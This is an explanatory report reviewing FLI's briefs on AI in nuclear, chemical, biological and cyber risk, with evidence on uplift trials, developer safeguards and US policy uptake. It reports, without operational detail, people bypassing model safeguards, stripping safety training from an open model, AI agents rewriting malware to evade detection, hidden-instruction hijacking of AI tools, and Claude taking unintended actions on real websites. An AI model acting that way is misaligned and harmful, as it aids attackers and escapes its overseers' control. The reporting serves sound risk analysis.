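| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, including many who had ordered several wrong pieces along with the right ones. Only 21% of those 56 succeeded in the laboratory, compared with 41% of those who chose correctly on the new count. Many participants had therefore failed at a step that needed no manual skill, often after bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may overstate how often other participants would have succeeded with the right pieces, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

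Some researchers think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, but one case from chemistry is weak evidence about growing viruses. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives their argument some support, because about one novice in 15 finished the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, although the organisers had provided a fully equipped laboratory.

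Automation might also replace some manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

Public evidence about the newest models comes mostly from planning exercises and simulations. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial without laboratory work. The result wasn't statistically significant, and the company was still early in its laboratory trials. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI's laboratory test of its latest model was simulated.

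### What developers decided

Developers have introduced safeguards without waiting for a conclusive trial. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own tests with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's listed measures for this level include real-time conversation filters, monitoring afterwards, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

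Chaudhry and Klein had warned that people could get around such safeguards with little effort. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used 2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

It can also be hard to decide what to block. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, and it banned accounts over them, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users were scientists, and the company couldn't tell whether their work was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. FLI's brief and most of the trials focus on novices. Chan and colleagues expect trained specialists to gain mostly speed and help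 with problems, but even a modest gain could matter more for someone who already has a laboratory.

### Four ways AI could worsen cyberattacks

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so a model's advice is much easier to act on than it is for chemical or biological attacks. *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) describes four dangers. AI could help attackers disable infrastructure such as hospitals and power supplies, or deceive and blackmail important people. Spies and criminals could steal the most advanced models from the companies that make them. Defenders could also come to rely on AI security systems they don't understand.

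Chaudhry and Klein also predicted that AI would make attacks possible for people with much less skill, and that AI systems would soon start hacking on their own initiative.

The prediction about skill looks right. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A political activist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, a criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers in the cyber cases used models that were available to anyone, and none used Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models. The company had released the first of these, Claude Mythos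 Preview, only on a restricted basis in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and describes them as atypical. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen the same trend more widely. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

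AI systems now carry out much of an attack themselves, although people still decide whom to attack. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group's human operators mostly adjusted the workflow. Chaudhry and Klein's prediction went further, to hacking that AI systems initiate themselves. The closest example may be in an Anthropic report from October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites.

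The evidence for the four dangers is mixed. The brief describes a scenario in which attackers cut off power to entire cities, but the attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly stole data, for spying or extortion. Some came close to physical systems. One group that broke into an energy company claimed it could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

The manipulation of important people for spying is well documented. The Russian group sent convincing fake messages to diplomats and officials, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Tricking a country's leaders into retaliation, which Chaudhry and Klein also feared, is a much bigger step.

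Chaudhry and Klein's discussion of model theft relies on an informal poll of security experts, for which they give no source. Criminals have found an easier way to get access to advanced AI. Anthropic describes attackers who stole the keys that companies use to access paid AI services, then used the victims' accounts to run their own attacks. This is much less serious than stealing a model's weights, because the company can cancel a stolen key.

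### Can AI help the defenders more?

AI can also help people find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. Chaudhry and Klein barely consider this and discuss AI in cyber defence almost entirely as a danger, warning of data poisoning and of systems that strike back at the wrong target. These concerns are reasonable, and Anthropic notes that criminals already try to hijack AI tools by hiding instructions in the text those tools read. But a policymaker who read only the brief would learn little about why defenders might want to use AI.

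Anthropic's Glasswing project has since used AI to find large numbers of software flaws, but few have a confirmed fix. By November 2026, its public list showed 217 flaws as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Finding flaws has become easy, but someone still has to write each repair, check that it doesn't break anything and get users to install it. Chaudhry and Klein foresaw this delay, though they were thinking of repairs after an attack.

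A longer list of known flaws could also help attackers until those flaws are fixed. The UK agency's assessment is more encouraging. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so such practice is still useful, though AI has made neglecting it riskier.

### Links between cyber, chemical and biological attacks

The convergence argument is most literal where one kind of attack leads to another. Chaudhry and Klein suggest that hackers could use AI to break into water treatment plants or high-security laboratories and expose people to dangerous chemicals or pathogens. Hackers might also steal research, disable hospitals during an outbreak, or manipulate the owners of companies that make DNA. These scenarios are all plausible, but the brief doesn't give a real example of any.

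The closest documented case is probably a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described as espionage. A group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic did not report that anyone had tampered with a chemical process or released a substance.

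## What did FLI ask the US government to do, and what came of it?

The three briefs contain about a dozen main requests. By late 2026 the US government had adopted a few of them in weaker forms, reversed some early steps and ignored the most ambitious requests.

| Request | Brief | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in nuclear command (NC3) | Nuclear | Partly adopted, as a statement of policy |
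| Meaningful human control over lethal force | Nuclear | Not law, though related proposals are before Congress |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear | Ignored |
| Better crisis hotlines | Nuclear | No clear progress |
| Testing before release | All three | Federal reporting duty reversed, some state disclosure rules |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Chemical and biological | Rejected |
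| Keeping hazardous information out of training data | Chemical and biological | Not required, though researchers have tested it |
| Customer and order checks for DNA | Chemical and biological | Partly adopted, then sent back for revision |
| Minimum security for AI developers | Cyber | Partly adopted |
| Registration of large training runs | Cyber; chemical and biological | Partly adopted, then reversed |
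| Licensing of advanced AI | Cyber; nuclear | Ignored |
| Strict liability for developers | Cyber; chemical and biological | Ignored |

Many other groups wanted the same things, and nothing so far shows that the briefs caused any of these measures. The cybersecurity brief came out 20 days before President Biden's executive order on AI, probably too late to influence it much.

### Human control of weapons

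In the nuclear brief, Chaudhry and Klein ask the United States to ban AI from the riskiest military decisions, or at least restrict it very tightly. Where the military does use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), they want "meaningful human control" at each step, by people who understand how the system reaches its conclusions. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An officer who looks at the radar data is more likely to catch a mistake than a president who sees only the word "attack".

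They want Congress to require the same standard for all potentially lethal force, because a conventional battle could escalate into a nuclear war. A Defense Department directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Chaudhry and Klein point out that that wording could allow very little judgment and that new leaders could change the directive.

Their own standard is also vague, because they ask the government to set criteria for meaningful control but don't offer a test that a court or an inspector could apply. The Federation of American Scientists later came closer by asking whether operators have the time, information, authority and training to override a system. A system that gave an officer 30 seconds and a single screen would fail that test, even though it would officially have a human in the loop.

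The obvious objection is that some weapons have to act fast, and a rule that slowed them down could get people killed. The crew of an air-defence battery, for example, may have only seconds to stop a missile. But acting fast is also dangerous. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the crews. A law could make an exception for defence against incoming missiles, but FLI's brief doesn't discuss one.

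US policy has moved furthest on the launch decision. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement restricts AI in early warning or intelligence, where it could mislead the people deciding whether to launch. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 100 states voting for it and the United States voting against.

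Any new law will probably come through the annual defence bill. Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through that bill. The 2026 act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many were meant to speed up adoption, though others require the Pentagon to write standards for its use of AI.

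The 2027 bill may go further. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to a June report by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Human responsibility is a weaker requirement than human control if it only determines who is blamed afterwards. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress was still considering the bill in early December.

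### No first use and hotlines

Chaudhry and Klein also want the United States to promise never to start a nuclear war. They argue that this would ease tensions and help expose fakes. With such a promise in place, a video of an American general ordering a surprise nuclear attack would look more suspicious.

Many nuclear strategists oppose a promise like this. Allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear weapons to deter conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, and might build their own if they lost that protection. The Biden administration considered no first use in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and rejected it as too risky, given the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were developing. Supporters of the promise reply that threatening to use nuclear weapons first gives an enemy a reason to strike early in a crisis.

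A promise not to use nuclear weapons first helps against fakes only if the other side believes it. China has made that promise since 1964, and many American officials still doubt it.

Congress has shown little interest in this kind of restraint. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, it has barred the Air Force every year since fiscal 2017 from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. The 2026 defense authorization act moved this rule into the US Code, the same article reports. These missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president who expected an attack would be under pressure to launch them before they were destroyed.

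Hotlines are a more direct answer to disinformation, since a leader can call to ask whether a video is real. The United States already has lines to Moscow and Beijing, and FLI wants to improve and expand them. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

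### Testing, model weights and training data

In the chemical and biological brief, Chaudhry and Klein call for explicit tests of whether general-purpose AI could help someone make chemical weapons. The tests would cover dangerous knowledge and the ability to deceive suppliers or arrange illegal payments. Auditors would check systems before launch, while the developer could still fix or withhold them.

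Biden's executive order took a step in this direction by requiring companies training the largest models to tell the government they were doing so and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department still has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, the Federation was still urging the government to expand it, and some members of Congress were trying to establish it in law.

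States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. In 2025 Congress considered a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for a decade, but Senator Marsha Blackburn successfully fought to remove it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

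Chaudhry and Klein want to restrict the release of model weights unless tests show that a model has no dangerous capabilities and that nobody could add them by further training. Almost any capable model can learn more chemistry, so a developer might never be able to prove that its model is safe to release.

Advocates of open weights argue that release lets outsiders study models and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by how much risk they add to what people can already do, and that research had rarely established this. Chaudhry and Klein reply that release is irreversible, so a government that waits for proof of harm will be too late. They cite Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models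 for less than $200.

The US government favored open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them. An American restriction would also have limited effect now, because the best open models are Chinese.

Chaudhry and Klein asked for hazardous information to be kept out of training data, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later tested this approach. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject but had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. It also made them resistant to being taught the missing material, through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300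 million tokens (words or parts of words). This matters most for open models, because people can easily undo their other safeguards.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when an AI system can search the web. A separate experiment at Anthropic in 2025 found a smaller effect. On a test of hazardous knowledge, filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by about a third.

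Besides filtering, Chaudhry and Klein's proposal for FLI would have the government classify some hazardous information under new secrecy levels. That would be much harder to justify than filtering, because scientists use a lot of the same knowledge to make vaccines and treatments.

### Checks on DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to get DNA from a supplier. Chaudhry and Klein want suppliers to verify who their customers are ("know your customer") and check what each ordered sequence could be used to make ("know your order"). This is one of FLI's most practical ideas, because these checks work whether or not a chatbot helped the buyer.

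AI can make orders harder to check. Most screening software looks for similarities to known dangerous sequences, so it may miss a redesigned toxin. In a study published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening tools missed many of them. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

In its brief, FLI also asks suppliers to check that they are corresponding with a human and that no AI is involved. This is now a poor test, because so many legitimate scientists use AI to write emails. Checking that the customer and laboratory are real would be more useful.

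Biden's executive order led to a framework in April 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers, but not other buyers, to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The Federation also supports screening, and notes that such measures are useful even if the worst AI-related biological risks never materialise.

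### Security, registration, licensing and liability

In the cybersecurity brief, Chaudhry and Klein compare leading AI companies to nuclear and high-risk biology laboratories, which have to meet minimum security standards. They want similar rules for AI developers, including a minimum number of security staff, simulated attacks and outside evaluations. These rules would make a model's weights harder to steal. California now requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The 2026 defence act directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI it buys, but neither measure sets a national minimum.

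Registration would tell the government who is training powerful models before they are finished. Biden's order did something similar for training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and for very large computing clusters. A cluster at the order's threshold could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second, so it would need at least:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

The order set a threshold 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a small specialised model can be dangerous too. These requirements ended when Trump revoked the order.

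Licensing would go further than registration, because the government could refuse to let a company deploy a model that had failed an independent audit. Critics in the industry argue that this would delay useful products and protect big companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. A high threshold for requiring a license would also spare most small companies, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models.

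Strict liability means a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Under the usual negligence standard, a victim has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care. For example, a $5 million safeguard that cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1% would save $10 million on average, so it would be worth buying. A company that expected courts to consider it careful enough already might skip the safeguard under negligence, but it would have a reason to buy it under strict liability.

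Developers object that they can't control what criminals do with a general-purpose tool. Chaudhry and Klein respond that without liability, companies have little reason to spend money on precautions.

Very large disasters pose a bigger problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example had only $200 million, the safeguard would save it $2 million on average, and the developer would still have a reason to skip it. Compulsory insurance could help, but FLI's briefs don't propose it.

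The federal government has adopted neither licensing nor strict liability, and shows little sign of doing so soon. On 19 November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### How FLI promoted its ideas

On 15 November 2023, the day after the brief came out, FLI showed the film *Artificial Escalation* in the US Capitol with Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, according to its newsletter that month, *Save the EU AI Act*. Chaudhry led a discussion of their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI bill, which would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. FLI was supporting an existing proposal, which Markey and Lieu had introduced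 in April 2023, before both the film and the brief. The bill didn't become law. Senator Elissa Slotkin has since proposed a similar ban in the AI Guardrails Act.

In February 2024, FLI answered a request for advice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. FLI's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) repeats the cyber brief's requests for registration, licensing and strict liability, often in the same words. It leaves out the specific request for minimum security standards at AI companies, which is odd in a submission to a cybersecurity agency.

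The submission also promotes "provably safe" AI, in which special chips would run only software that carries a mathematical proof that it follows certain rules. Such a proof requires precisely stated rules, and nobody knows how to write a rule like "never help a criminal" that precisely, although it is possible for one like "never write to this file".

FLI took a more diplomatic approach with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. FLI's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) grew out of almost three years of talks between experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It proposes that these states keep launch systems physically separate from AI that gives warnings or advice, and check AI warnings against another source. They would also promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems or poison the data those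 systems use.

The framework doesn't call for a no-first-use policy. It acknowledges that it may be "utopian" to expect rivals to reveal their algorithms, and that inspectors can count missiles but can't see software. It suggests starting with a joint declaration on human control, since all five governments have already made similar statements separately or in small groups.

### The "Converging Risks" project

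FLI's biggest investment in the subject was a $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for an 18-month project, which the Federation announced in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). FLI described the project in its newsletter as "global risk convergence research". The Federation held six roundtables and six policy briefings, and more than 300 people attended its workshops. The project's main report, *Converging Risks*, came out in May 2026.

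The report uses a common model from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

For example, a criminal group that wants to black out a city is a threat, a flaw in the power company's software is a vulnerability, and the deaths in hospitals without power are a consequence. The model multiplies the three, so if AI raised each one by 20%, the total risk would rise by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728). The formula expresses the convergence argument well, but nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the Federation treats the formula as a rough guide. It also notes that the categories can overlap, since an AI system that escaped human control would itself become a threat.

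The report also describes three views of where AI is going. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and systems that don't work. The "normal technology" view compares AI to electricity, which changed society over decades as people reorganised around it. The "autonomous power" view is that AI may soon exceed human abilities and become very hard to control. The Federation doesn't choose one, but most of its advice is for a future somewhere between the last two. The mirage view is already hard to reconcile with the AI-enabled cyberattacks of 2026.

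The Federation agrees with FLI's briefs on several points, including human control, protection of model weights and crisis communication, but it doesn't recommend licensing, strict liability or a no-first-use policy. It puts more emphasis on hiring technical staff, measuring what AI can do and reporting accidents. It treats the California and New York laws as ways to gather evidence rather than as finished models for a federal law.

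It also says much more than FLI's cyber brief about using AI for defence. It suggests releasing risky models in stages, so that hospitals, power companies and other defenders can use them before attackers do. This approach fits better with an administration that opposes heavy regulation, and it would still help if predictions about AI were wrong. But it would give the government less power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

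The differences suggest that FLI's funding didn't determine the conclusions, but the project is still weak evidence of outside interest in the briefs. Most of the briefs' documented uptake comes from FLI or organisations it funds. No congressional hearing, Congressional Research Service report or academic article that cites or criticises them has turned up. The briefs may have had more influence than this suggests, since congressional staff can use a brief in a meeting without citing it.
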